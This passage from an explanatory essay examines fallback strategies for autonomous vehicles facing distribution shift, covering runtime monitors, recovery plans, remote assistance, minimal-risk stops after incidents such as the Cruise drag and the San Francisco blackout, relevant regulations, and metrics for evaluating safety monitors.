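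At every step the controller computes two plans. The normal plan uses the camera and pursues the task. The recovery plan uses only the dependable measurements and must reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps for any wind within stated limits. Both plans must start with the same action, so that the rest of the recovery plan is still valid after the vehicle takes that action. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the vehicle continues with the recovery plan instead of having to compute a new one without the camera.

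In a simulated road crossing, the drone first kept a landing place on the near side within reach. It slowed down and did not cross until it had found a plan for landing on the far side. A comparison drone planned its emergency landing only after losing its vision, and came down on the road.

The more realistic test used an aircraft taxiing along a runway in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator. The network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line, and all 40,000 of its training images came from clear mornings. In 20 runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds. The estimates degraded at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

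The researchers then added the recovery plan, braking to a halt using only the measured speed. They set the alarm threshold with 100 calibration runs in varied weather and tested the system on 900 more. With an allowed risk of 10% per run, the aircraft never left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the system braked, the aircraft would otherwise have failed. False alarms were close to zero for allowed risks as low as 5%.

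The test is good evidence that a vehicle can survive a failure of vision in rain if it has prepared for one, but the statistical guarantee is harder to carry over to a car. If the weather in use follows the same pattern as in calibration, the chance of a safe run is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|A|+1}$$

where $\delta$ is a risk level that engineers choose and $|A|$ is the number of calibration runs in which the vision failed. A total risk of 10% requires at least nine recorded failures. A risk of one in a million, which is closer to what a fleet of cars would need, requires almost a million. The guarantee also weakens by an unknown amount if the weather in use differs from that in calibration, so it gives little protection from a shift that nobody expected.

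Rain can undermine the recovery plan as well, because the method assumes that engineers know how the vehicle moves, apart from bounded disturbances. A plan based on stopping a car in 58 m will not work on a wet road where the car needs 92 m. The recovery plan deals with lost vision, but it also needs an estimate of grip to determine how hard the car can brake.

The aircraft responded the same way to every kind of weather, without identifying which kind it was. This supports the simpler policy of using one fallback for any alarm, but the single response worked because braking was suitable throughout the test. No single response would have suited the drone, since landing was safe in one place and dangerous a few metres away, but the right choice depended on its location rather than on why its vision had failed. Knowing the cause helps most when the cause changes which recovery plans will work,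 as loss of grip does.

### When the fault lies in the route

A controller that prevents collisions may still carry out a bad command. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied commands that look safe for the next few seconds but lead to failure later, such as missing a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or running out of fuel. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would break a safety limit or make the rest of the trip impossible. The vehicle then falls back to following the lane and slowing down.

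They injected faulty commands into simulated motorway drives and ran each method 108 times:

| Method | Share of trips completed |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% |
| Simplex, checking vehicle safety only | 44% |
| Prediction of vehicle safety only | 48% |
| Prediction of safety and the rest of the trip | 73% |

The comparison is limited evidence against Simplex because the researchers chose faults that a collision check cannot detect, and only their own monitor and a simpler version of it checked for those faults. Faulty commands also differ from distribution shift, although an outdated map at new roadworks could cause a similar problem.

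With the new monitor, the car failed to complete 30 trips, and the fallback had taken over in all of them. The car broke a vehicle safety limit in 24 of these trips, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Late or missed detection played a part in only nine, so better monitoring would have helped in a minority of cases at most. The fallback's response of following the lane more slowly was often wrong in dense traffic, which is a reason to consider traffic when choosing a fallback.

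### When one shift disables both controllers

Two controllers offer much less protection if the same event can disable both. Suppose each fails on 1% of rainy trips. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in 10,000. If a tenth of the main controller's failures have a cause that also disables the trusted one, both fail on about 11 trips in 10,000. Reducing the trusted controller's other failures barely changes that figure, because about 10 of those 11 double failures come from the shared cause.

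The most obvious shared part is a sensor, but there are others. The pairs below follow from how the parts work and are not test results:

| Shared part | Shift or fault that affects both | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Spray, low sun or dirt on the lens | A fallback that uses radar, lidar or wheel speed |
| Training data | A road type absent from the data | A hand-written controller |
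| Assumed grip | Rain or ice | A grip estimate, or a cautious assumed value |
| Map | Roadworks or a new junction | Checks against what the sensors detect |
| Computer or operating system | A crash of the software | Separate hardware |

Software should have its own row because a proof about the trusted controller assumes that the controller runs. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety controller and the switching logic must both execute in every control cycle. If an operating system fault crashes either of them, the guarantee no longer holds.

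Robust imitative planning has a form of the training-data problem. Its networks are trained on different samples of the same drives and receive the same sensor data. If none of those drives includes a roundabout, the networks may all rate the same wrong path highest. Their disagreement would then be low and would not trigger a request for help. So although high disagreement is a reason for caution, low disagreement is weak evidence that a plan is safe.

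Sinha and colleagues avoid a shared camera by not allowing the recovery plan to use the vision network, so the plan can do very little. The taxiing aircraft can brake because its speed is known, but without vision it cannot follow the centre line for another kilometre. A fallback with its own radar or lidar could keep driving for longer, but it would still have to drive well. In the VISTA tests, the policies that used lidar crashed in well over half of their runs.

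The flight control system of Boeing's 777 has three parallel channels, each with three different makes of processor. It also pairs a newer, more sophisticated controller with a simpler one based on the 747, so that one design error is less likely to affect both. A car maker could similarly combine a learned driving system with an older rule-based one. But if the rule-based system took its list of objects from the same perception network as the learned one, both would miss any pedestrian the network failed to detect.

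When driving models share parts, the car does not have to identify the exact cause of a shift if it can tell which part has stopped working. Dirt, spray and low sun, for example, all rule out a fallback that depends on the camera. Engineers could give the car a list of the parts each fallback needs, so that it can exclude any fallback whose parts are in doubt before comparing the expected harm of the rest.

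### Are such fallbacks too cautious?

A justified slowdown adds little travel time. Slowing from 25 m/s to 15.9 m/s for ten kilometres of heavy rain lengthens the drive from about 6.7 minutes to 10.5. A common objection to cautious fallbacks is that the car will drive slowly too often. This objection is stronger when the car slows for no reason, because passengers lose time and following traffic has to brake without any gain in safety.

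Much of this excess caution comes from the switching rule. Engineers usually cannot calculate the recoverable set exactly, so they use a smaller set that they can prove to be safe. Jäger and colleagues explain that the smaller this set is, the earlier the car has to switch, including in situations the main controller would have handled. Using a single set for all conditions adds to the caution, because engineers have to base it on wet grip even for dry days. In the earlier example, the car would drive at 70 km/h where 90 km/h would be safe.

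Their own method avoids this by assembling the set during operation from parts calculated in advance for different conditions. On their robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. This is fast enough to repeat the calculation at every step, at least for a small robot with simple dynamics. A car could use the same principle with a rain sensor and a grip estimate. Knowing the cause of a shift would then reduce unnecessary caution as well as risk.

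Another way to interfere less is to use a safety filter, which changes each of the main controller's commands only as much as safety requires instead of handing over control altogether. Jäger and colleagues object that near the edge of the safe set the filter may switch on and off rapidly, which makes the ride jerky and wears out the actuators.

A monitor that predicts further ahead can also help. In Tsai and Hariri's simulations, a monitor that predicted only one step ahead switched to the fallback about 17 times per run, and the car completed 52% of trips. With four steps, it switched about five times and the car completed 72%. The earlier warnings prevented situations that would have required repeated intervention. But predicting further ahead also caused more false alarms. On drives without injected faults, the monitor rejected 1% of good commands when it predicted one step ahead and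 8% when it predicted four.

The more radical alternative is to improve the main model while the car is in use, so that the car needs the fallback less often. The adaptive version of robust imitative planning records what the expert does when the networks disagree, then updates the networks on that example. Filos and colleagues tested it on the scenes where their unadapted method had done worst, including a roundabout, and success rose with the number of demonstrations. Unlike a cautious fallback, it could eventually let the car handle a new road type at normal speed.

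This approach cannot help at the first encounter, because the car does not yet have demonstrations to learn from. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach needs many examples and that the car may forget old skills as it learns new ones. A car that has just learned to negotiate a roundabout might become worse at ordinary junctions, and nobody would have tested the updated model before the car used it on the road.

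Sha and colleagues designed Simplex for new factory software that engineers wanted to use but could not yet trust. An updated driving model is in the same position. Engineers can let it drive if a trusted fallback controller, which the updates do not change, is ready to take over. Adaptation is therefore a way to use the fallback less often, but it makes having one more important while the model is still learning.

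## Remote help and stopping when there is no driver

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, and its backup controller may also be stuck, for instance when roadworks close the only lane on its map. The car can then ask a person elsewhere for advice, take another route, drive on more slowly, pull over or stop where it is. Its operator can also keep it from starting the trip.

These options run out as the trip goes on. The operator can cancel a trip only before it begins, and the car can reroute only until it passes the last turning. Pulling over requires a free stretch of kerb or shoulder within reach. Stopping in the lane is almost always possible, so it tends to be the last option left.

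Duvallet explains in *Fallback* that the planner in Kodiak AI's driverless trucks works out fallback paths as well as normal ones, while a monitor checks more than 1,000 components. After a fault, the truck follows the fallback path to a controlled stop in a safe place. This resembles the recovery plans that Sinha and colleagues tested, although Duvallet gives no failure rates. His examples are a cut sensor cable and a flat tyre, which the truck can detect directly. In an unusual scene, every component may still be working, and companies mostly use remote help for such scenes.

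### How remote assistance works

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people help their vehicles from a distance. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only give information or advice, and that a truck that gets no answer carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, a robotaxi developer, described the steps in its own reply:

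1. The car meets something unusual, such as odd traffic controls at a pick-up area, and comes to a safe stop.
2. It sends a request with information about the scene and a proposed plan.
3. A person approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.
4. The driving system checks its surroundings again and moves only if it finds the manoeuvre safe.
5. If this does not solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

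Motional's remote staff see through the car's exterior cameras and sensors but have no view of the cabin. Staff at Zoox, another robotaxi company, also see the car's planned next action.

Remote agents usually answer requests from many cars instead of watching a particular one. Waymo's letter describes a pool of agents who each take a request, answer it and return to the pool, with an average response time of "a matter of seconds". About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Waymo's cars also send requests when they could proceed confidently without help, and they resolve the vast majority before an agent answers.

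All seven companies leave the driving to the vehicle in normal operation, and most rule out remote driving altogether. Tesla is the main exception. As a last resort, its staff can remotely take over a nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on replies from seven companies, criticises the delay in transmission. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. Delay is a weaker objection to remote advice, because a car that has already stopped does not move while it waits. The time until a person becomes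 free matters more, and it depends on how often cars ask for help. All seven companies refused to disclose how often people step in.

Motional reported that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% in 2026, after its cars had become better at changing lanes. These shares do not show whether the total number of sessions fell, but they suggest that remote staff now spend more of their time on other, possibly stranger, problems.

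### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote help lowers risk only if the person is right more often than the car would be alone. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in Austin, Texas, in which the person was wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, but nobody was hurt.

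Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. A month earlier, Waymo had notified regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software, following an investigation into similar incidents in Austin.

Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but neither problem is likely to explain the agent's answer. The agent was in Michigan, and so was not one of Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who hold Philippine licences. The stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a picture half a second old would also have shown them.

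The office is more persuasive when it questions the companies' assurance that their cars reject dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensor data, and Waymo describes one that delayed a manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter the path. But it is much harder for a car to check the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure.

It can still weigh that answer against what it already knew. Suppose the car puts the chance of active signals at 60%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the remaining chance is

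$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.02}{0.6 \times 0.02 + 0.4 \times 0.98} \approx 0.03$$

A 3% chance of driving past boarding children is probably too high when the alternative is waiting another minute. A second "No" from an independent agent would reduce that chance to about 0.06%. Asking a second agent would be wasteful for most requests, but reasonable when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

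### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion.

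Waymo (2026) described the incident in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose far above normal, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

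Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. The company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates how many cars were stuck at dark signals. The stops averaged about two per car, but some later accounts count each stop as a separate car. For example, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

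The worst known harm was to the emergency services. SFCTA's account of a March 2026 city hearing lists an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes and fire crews blocked at two fires, including the substation fire. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and waited 53 minutes on at least one call. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that first responders had to move.

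Remote help is economical because cars usually need it at different times. A power failure gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. Suppose that $N$ cars each drive for $D$ minutes on average between requests, and that the staff can answer $C$ requests a minute. Once the staff are fully busy, the average wait is roughly

$$W = \frac{N}{C} - D$$

With 800 cars and staff who can answer 80 requests a minute (an invented figure), the results are as follows:

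| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if nobody had to wait | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 13 | Seconds | Few |
| 8 minutes | 100 | 2 minutes | 160 |
| 4 minutes | 200 | 6 minutes | 480 |

The wait triples when the time between requests falls from eight minutes to four. The formula also treats each car as a separate case, so it leaves out the effect of stuck cars on one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in the right order.

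Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The distinction between software failure and operational failure is useful but hard to draw here, because engineers had programmed the cars to wait for an answer, which was safe only as long as answers came quickly.

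Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there request help less often. The cause of a shift is much easier to identify from the whole fleet than from one car. A single car cannot distinguish a broken signal from a blackout, but 50 requests from neighbouring streets in ten minutes almost certainly indicate a blackout. In the example, if this information raised the time between each car's requests from 4 minutes to 20, demand would fall to 40 requests a minute and the queue would disappear without extra staff.

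The remedy carries a risk. Police officers directed traffic at some junctions during the blackout, and a car that crosses dark junctions more decisively has to recognise their signals without help. Waymo has not published results on how the updated cars handle this.

More information about the blackout would not help if the phone network failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or a flood. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, not to lost connections. A larger disaster could cause both problems at once, so cars need a way to clear the road without remote help.

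### Where the car stops

Smith questions whether a pause in a live lane counts as a minimal risk condition. He has argued for four years that SAE should set a minimum standard for the term. He thinks a system that simply pauses in active traffic, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4, because it depends on a person to resolve the situation.

The danger of a stop depends partly on whether other drivers can see the car in time. Suppose a driver is following at 80 km/h in fog with 50 metres of visibility, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes on a dry road. That driver needs 69 metres to avoid a stationary car, and so would hit it at about 58 km/h. If the car ahead keeps moving at 40 km/h, 26 metres is enough. At that speed, the slow car could itself stop within about 15 metres if it reacts in half a second. Driving on slowly to the next exit is therefore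 safer than stopping in the lane, provided the car's sensors still work reliably at that distance.

A stop also has to suit the condition that caused it. The following comparisons are inferences from how traffic and vehicles behave:

| Cause and place | What the stop achieves | What can still go wrong | A better option, if available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain, wide shoulder | Takes the car out of traffic | Another vehicle may slide onto the shoulder | Drive slowly to an exit or car park |
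| Fog, live lane | Prevents the car from hitting something ahead | Drivers behind see it too late | Keep moving slowly and leave the road |
| Flooded road | Keeps the car out of the water, if it stops early enough | The water may rise around it | Turn back while the road behind is clear |
| Dark signal, junction | Avoids a conflict with crossing traffic | The car blocks cross traffic and emergency vehicles | Wait before the junction, then take turns |
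| Collision with a person | Avoids moving while someone may be under the car | The car blocks the lane | Stay until somebody has checked |

Pulling onto a wide shoulder in the rain comes closest to what people usually mean by a safe stop. The car still has to find the edge of the road, which may be difficult if the rain has disabled its camera.

### When pulling over made a crash worse

The last row of the table reflects a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching almost 8 mph, before its final stop. She was seriously injured.

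In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel published a report commissioned by Cruise, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The software had misread the impact as a collision with the side of the car, for which it was programmed to pull over and clear the lane. The woman's legs were visible in one camera's footage throughout, but the system did not classify or track her after the impact. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

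California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

Pulling over is a sensible response to a scrape with another car. It was disastrous here because the system chose it for the wrong cause and did not allow for the possibility of error. If $p$ is the chance that someone is under the car, $H$ the harm from moving in that case, and $h$ the harm from blocking the lane needlessly, the car should stay put whenever

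$$p > \frac{h}{H + h}$$

If moving onto a trapped person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane, even a 0.1% chance that someone is trapped is enough to justify staying stopped. The car can choose well without identifying the collision correctly, as long as its calculation includes the worst plausible cause.

According to the NTSB, a Waymo car in a later collision in Santa Monica, California, braked but still hit a student, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb. This was a much easier case than Cruise's because the student could walk away from the car, but the order of events is still a good model: the car stops at once, a person assesses the scene, and the car then clears the lane.

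### Floods and trips that should not start

Unlike the car in the Cruise crash, which misidentified what had happened, a Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, recognised a hazard and still responded badly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the unoccupied car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reports, and nobody was hurt.

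Slowing down is the standard cautious response and works well on a wet road, but it does little for a car that enters deep water. A car that weighs 2.2 tonnes and covers about nine square metres begins to float when the water rises roughly 25 centimetres above its underside, if little leaks in. That estimate does not depend on speed, so slowing down helps only if the car uses the extra time to stop before the water or turn around.

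The car's assessment was also uncertain, since the report describes the water as "potentially" untraversable. Stopping for every large puddle on a fast road would cause rear-end collisions. But if driving into a flood is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, then by the same inequality as in the Cruise example, the car should stop when the chance of deep water exceeds about 1%. A lorry close behind would change that threshold, which is a reason to start braking gently at the first sign of water.

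Waymo recalled the fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems in 3,791 vehicles. According to its report, the defect is that a car on a faster road may slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. Waymo had no permanent software fix when it filed the report in May, so it temporarily restricted the conditions in which the cars may operate, using weather-related controls and map changes. The cars now avoid faster roads when and where flooding is more likely.

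The interim measure lets the operator, which may have hours to decide, make the decision instead of the car, which has only seconds. The car also does not have to judge the depth of the water if it never encounters any. The broadest version of this measure is to suspend the service altogether. A few days after the San Francisco blackout, Waymo paused rides in the Bay Area because of a flash flood warning, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

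False alarms do less harm before a trip starts than on the road. A cancelled trip loses the operator a fare and delays the passenger, whereas an unnecessary stop on a fast road can cause a crash. However, the passenger may take an ordinary taxi into the same storm, so cancelling reduces the operator's risk by more than it reduces the total risk. Forecasts also cover wide areas and can miss a single flooded underpass. Cars already on the road when a warning arrives need somewhere to go. In San Francisco, Waymo had its cars park and then brought them back to depots in waves to avoid adding to traffic.

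Weather controls therefore reduce how often a car meets a flood, but the permanent remedy must still make the car stop when it meets one.

### What the rules require

Regulators generally define the stop by its result or its braking limits and leave the choice of place to the manufacturer:

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for lane-keeping systems with a driver on board | In force since 2021 | Slow down, normally by no more than 4 m/s², with hazard lights on |
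| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for driverless vehicles | In force since 2022 | Stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road |
| German law on autonomous driving | In force since 2021 | Reach a minimal risk condition if the radio link to the supervisor fails |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full implementation planned for late 2027 | Drive as safely as a careful and competent human; detailed rules to follow |
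| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force | Justify the system's safety, including its fallback, in a safety case |
| US federal rules | No specific standard for the manoeuvre | California requires driverless cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition |

The braking limit in Regulation 157 protects the traffic behind, but it lengthens the stopping distance. At 4 m/s², a car needs 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h, which is further than it can see in dense fog. The limit works only if the car has already slowed to suit the visibility.

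The EU wording is more useful for choosing a response, because the safest possible place to stop can be different in a flood than after a camera failure. It still does not define what counts as safe enough when every available place is bad. Smith's proposal for a minimum standard would address this.

Germany's approach gives a formal role to a remote technical supervisor, who can stop the vehicle or authorise particular manoeuvres (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*). Requiring a car to stop when its link to the supervisor fails makes sense for one vehicle, since nobody can then help it. But if a power failure takes down the network across a district, the same rule could stop every driverless car there at about the same time. To prevent this, regulators would have to consider the fleet as well as the vehicle.

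The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, as Senator Markey's office points out. Markey has announced a bill that covers reporting, transmission delays, and the location and qualifications of staff. The San Francisco failure suggests that such a law should also cover capacity, for instance by requiring operators to show how many requests they can answer at once and what their cars do when the queue is full.

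### Is stopping safe whatever the cause?

Many engineers see stopping as the only response that needs no diagnosis, and there are serious arguments for this view. A stationary car has no kinetic energy of its own, so it is very unlikely to run anyone over. Stopping doesn't require knowledge of a new road layout, a second driving model or a working phone network, and it gives a person time to look at the scene. A system that tries to identify the cause first may get it wrong, as Cruise's did, and then choose a response worse than staying still.

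Several of the cases above support this defence. In Austin, the car was safe while it waited for an answer to its question and became dangerous when it moved. In San Antonio, a prompt stop would have kept the car there out of the water. The Cruise crash also supports staying put rather than pulling over by default. Published accounts of the San Francisco outage describe delays and blocked roads, but no crash caused by a stalled Waymo car. At city speeds, most drivers can see a stopped car and go around it.

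The argument for stopping is weakest where being stationary is itself dangerous, as in fog on a fast road, on a level crossing or beside rising water. In these situations the car must detect that its position is part of the hazard, though it does not need an exact diagnosis. The argument also omits harm to people who are not near the car. A patient in a delayed ambulance can suffer even if the stop was safe for everyone in the street, and the harm grows when hundreds of cars respond the same way.

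Stopping is therefore a good first response at low speed, but it is a poor final response in a live lane. A car that stops to wait for help should have a time limit, after which it tries to clear the road by itself unless moving could injure someone. The limit might be a minute at an unlit traffic light and much less on a motorway in fog. After a collision with a person, there should be no time limit after which the car moves by itself.

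## Testing whether the response reduces risk

Engineers can seldom tell from road incidents whether a response lowered the risk, because they can't see what would have happened without it. In a simulator, they can run the same scene with and without the response and count the crashes. They have to test the monitor, identification, choice and fallback together. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of dangerous shifts, the car correctly identifies 90% of those, and the right fallback prevents 70% of the resulting crashes. If a wrong identification prevents none, the whole system prevents about 57% of crashes from dangerous shifts, minus any crashes its false alarms cause.

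### Three measures of a monitor

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed measures that show a monitor's benefits and costs side by side. Each situation has a safety return $R^S$, which is high if the vehicle stays out of danger afterwards, and a mission return $R^M$, which is high if it makes progress. They compare a perception model $f$ on its own, the same model with a monitor $m$, and a perfect model $f^*$, and average over the test set:

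$$\text{Safety gain} = \text{mean}\big(R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\big)$$

$$\text{Residual hazard} = \text{mean}\big(R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\big)$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \text{mean}\big(R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\big)$$

For example, take 200 simulated drives, with a safety return of 1 for a drive without a crash and a mission return of 1 for a drive that reaches its destination:

| | No monitor | With monitor |
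|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 20 | 10 |
| Stops short of the destination | 0 | 40 |
| Completed drives | 180 | 150 |

The safety gain is 10/200, or 0.05. If a perfect model would never crash, the residual hazard is also 0.05. The availability cost is 30/200, or 0.15. The monitor's own stops may have caused some of the ten remaining crashes. Such crashes reduce the safety gain, which is negative if a monitor causes more crashes than it prevents.

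Residual hazard leaves out any crash that perfect perception would not prevent. A car with perfect perception can still skid in rain, so a test of responses to lost grip should also report the total number of crashes.

### Scoring images and scoring drives

The same monitor can score well or badly depending on what engineers measure. Guerin and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to test a scene in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, running it 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and rain. The car braked if its detector found a pedestrian in the danger zone, or if a monitor flagged low contrast or implausible detections.

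| What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time in whole runs | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors with little downside when scored by image. It prevented half of the accidents when scored by run, but cut driving time by 80%. There were only about eight accidents to prevent, so the true share prevented could plausibly be anywhere between 16% and 84%. The simulated car stopped instantly and never set off again. A real car needs some distance to stop, so it would probably avoid fewer accidents, but it would lose less driving time if it could resume after a false alarm.

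False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone, and if the monitor rejected every candidate, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The safety gain was 0.805 when they scored the candidate zones and 0.108 when they scored the landing itself. A car is similarly less safe if it wrongly rejects a usable hard shoulder and stops in its lane.

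In their April 2026 study of runway detection, Dario and colleagues used the three measures to compare different kinds of monitor on a common footing. Every monitor had to catch the errors of one model on one set of images, so safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate of 0.202, apart from rounding. The combinations performed as follows:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
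|---|---|---|---|
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| OOD and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The first two pairs catch equally many errors, but the pair with the model-scope monitor loses about a quarter less availability. Adding the OOD monitor to that pair catches 23 more errors per 1,000 images and rejects 108 more correct outputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the aircraft does after a rejection, which the study does not cover. The study scores each image separately, without a fallback, and counts every rejected error as a removed hazard.

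*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same measures to a monitor for driving perception. The shared units make these studies easier to compare, but Guerin and colleagues warn that a monitor's score may not hold for another model or application.

### Four policies on the same scenes

To find out whether the cause of an alarm matters, engineers would have to run the same closed-loop scenes under four policies:

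- **No monitor:** the normal driving model continues throughout.
- **Single response:** the car responds to every alarm in the same way.
- **Identified cause:** the car chooses a response according to the cause it has identified.
- **True cause:** the car receives the correct cause from the simulator and chooses from the same list of responses.

The differences between their crash rates separate the contributions of the chain. The last column uses the invented figures from the earlier example of rain and rural roads, with 90% accurate identification:

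| Comparison | What the difference measures | Crashes prevented per million alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor and single response | The value of an alarm with one fallback | 30.5 |
| Single response and identified cause | The value of identification as it works now | 7 |
| Identified cause and true cause | The loss from wrong or late identification | 2 |
| Single response and true cause | The most that identification could add | 9 |

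The bottom row is worth measuring first because it does not require a working identification system. If knowing the true cause prevents hardly any crashes, engineers don't need to build one. If the true-cause policy does worse than the single response, the list of responses is wrong. The identified-cause policy can also do worse than the single response if its accuracy is below the break-even point.

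The single response must be the best one available, and engineers should choose it using scenes separate from the test scenes. Otherwise, identifying the cause may look valuable only because the alternative was poor. If identification takes a second but the true cause is available immediately, the third row combines the effects of identification errors and delay. An extra set of runs that supplies the true cause a second late would separate these effects.

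The test scenes should include ordinary driving, where false alarms cause harm and even a perfect OOD detector misses the model's errors. They should also include some causes of shift not on the car's list. Engineers can then weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road.

Keeping the scenes the same is difficult. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) replayed CARLA scenes with 13 alternative actions each, such as braking or steering left. Each alternative to the expert's own action lasted 2.5 seconds, then the expert driver resumed control. They replayed every route from its beginning and checked that the histories matched, but they do not assume that the simulator was in exactly the same state each time. After these checks, 606 complete scenes remained from 24,116 attempted runs.

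The car's response can also change the encounter, which *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls "closed-loop drift". For example, a car that slows down in rain may reach a crossing after the pedestrian has left. The paper adjusts the other road users during the run so that the intended encounter still happens. In a test of fallbacks, this could hide a real benefit of slowing down, since a slower car may meet some hazards less often. Engineers could run the test with fixed traffic to estimate the overall effect, and again with adjusted traffic to see how the car copes once the encounter occurs.

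### The nearest studies

A brief search of preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that had run all four policies, though one may exist. The closest match was *AutoAgent0*, which tests three driving models on the Fail2Drive routes with and without a recovery system, averaging over three matched repetitions. The recovery system improved all three models, and driving scores rose more on the shifted routes. It also nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, but in some cases the car avoided a collision by stopping and then could not find an acceptable way to continue.

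This is good evidence that a runtime response can help in simulation. But the gain does not show how much knowing the cause helps, because the recovery system chooses a manoeuvre from the scene and from feedback on rejected plans, without identifying a shift factor. The researchers also added trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles, so some of the gain may come from better perception.

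*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) offers a useful control for the four-policy test. It compares ways of choosing a fallback in CARLA, using the same path planner and tracking controller for each. Differences in results then reflect the choice of fallback rather than how well the car carries it out.

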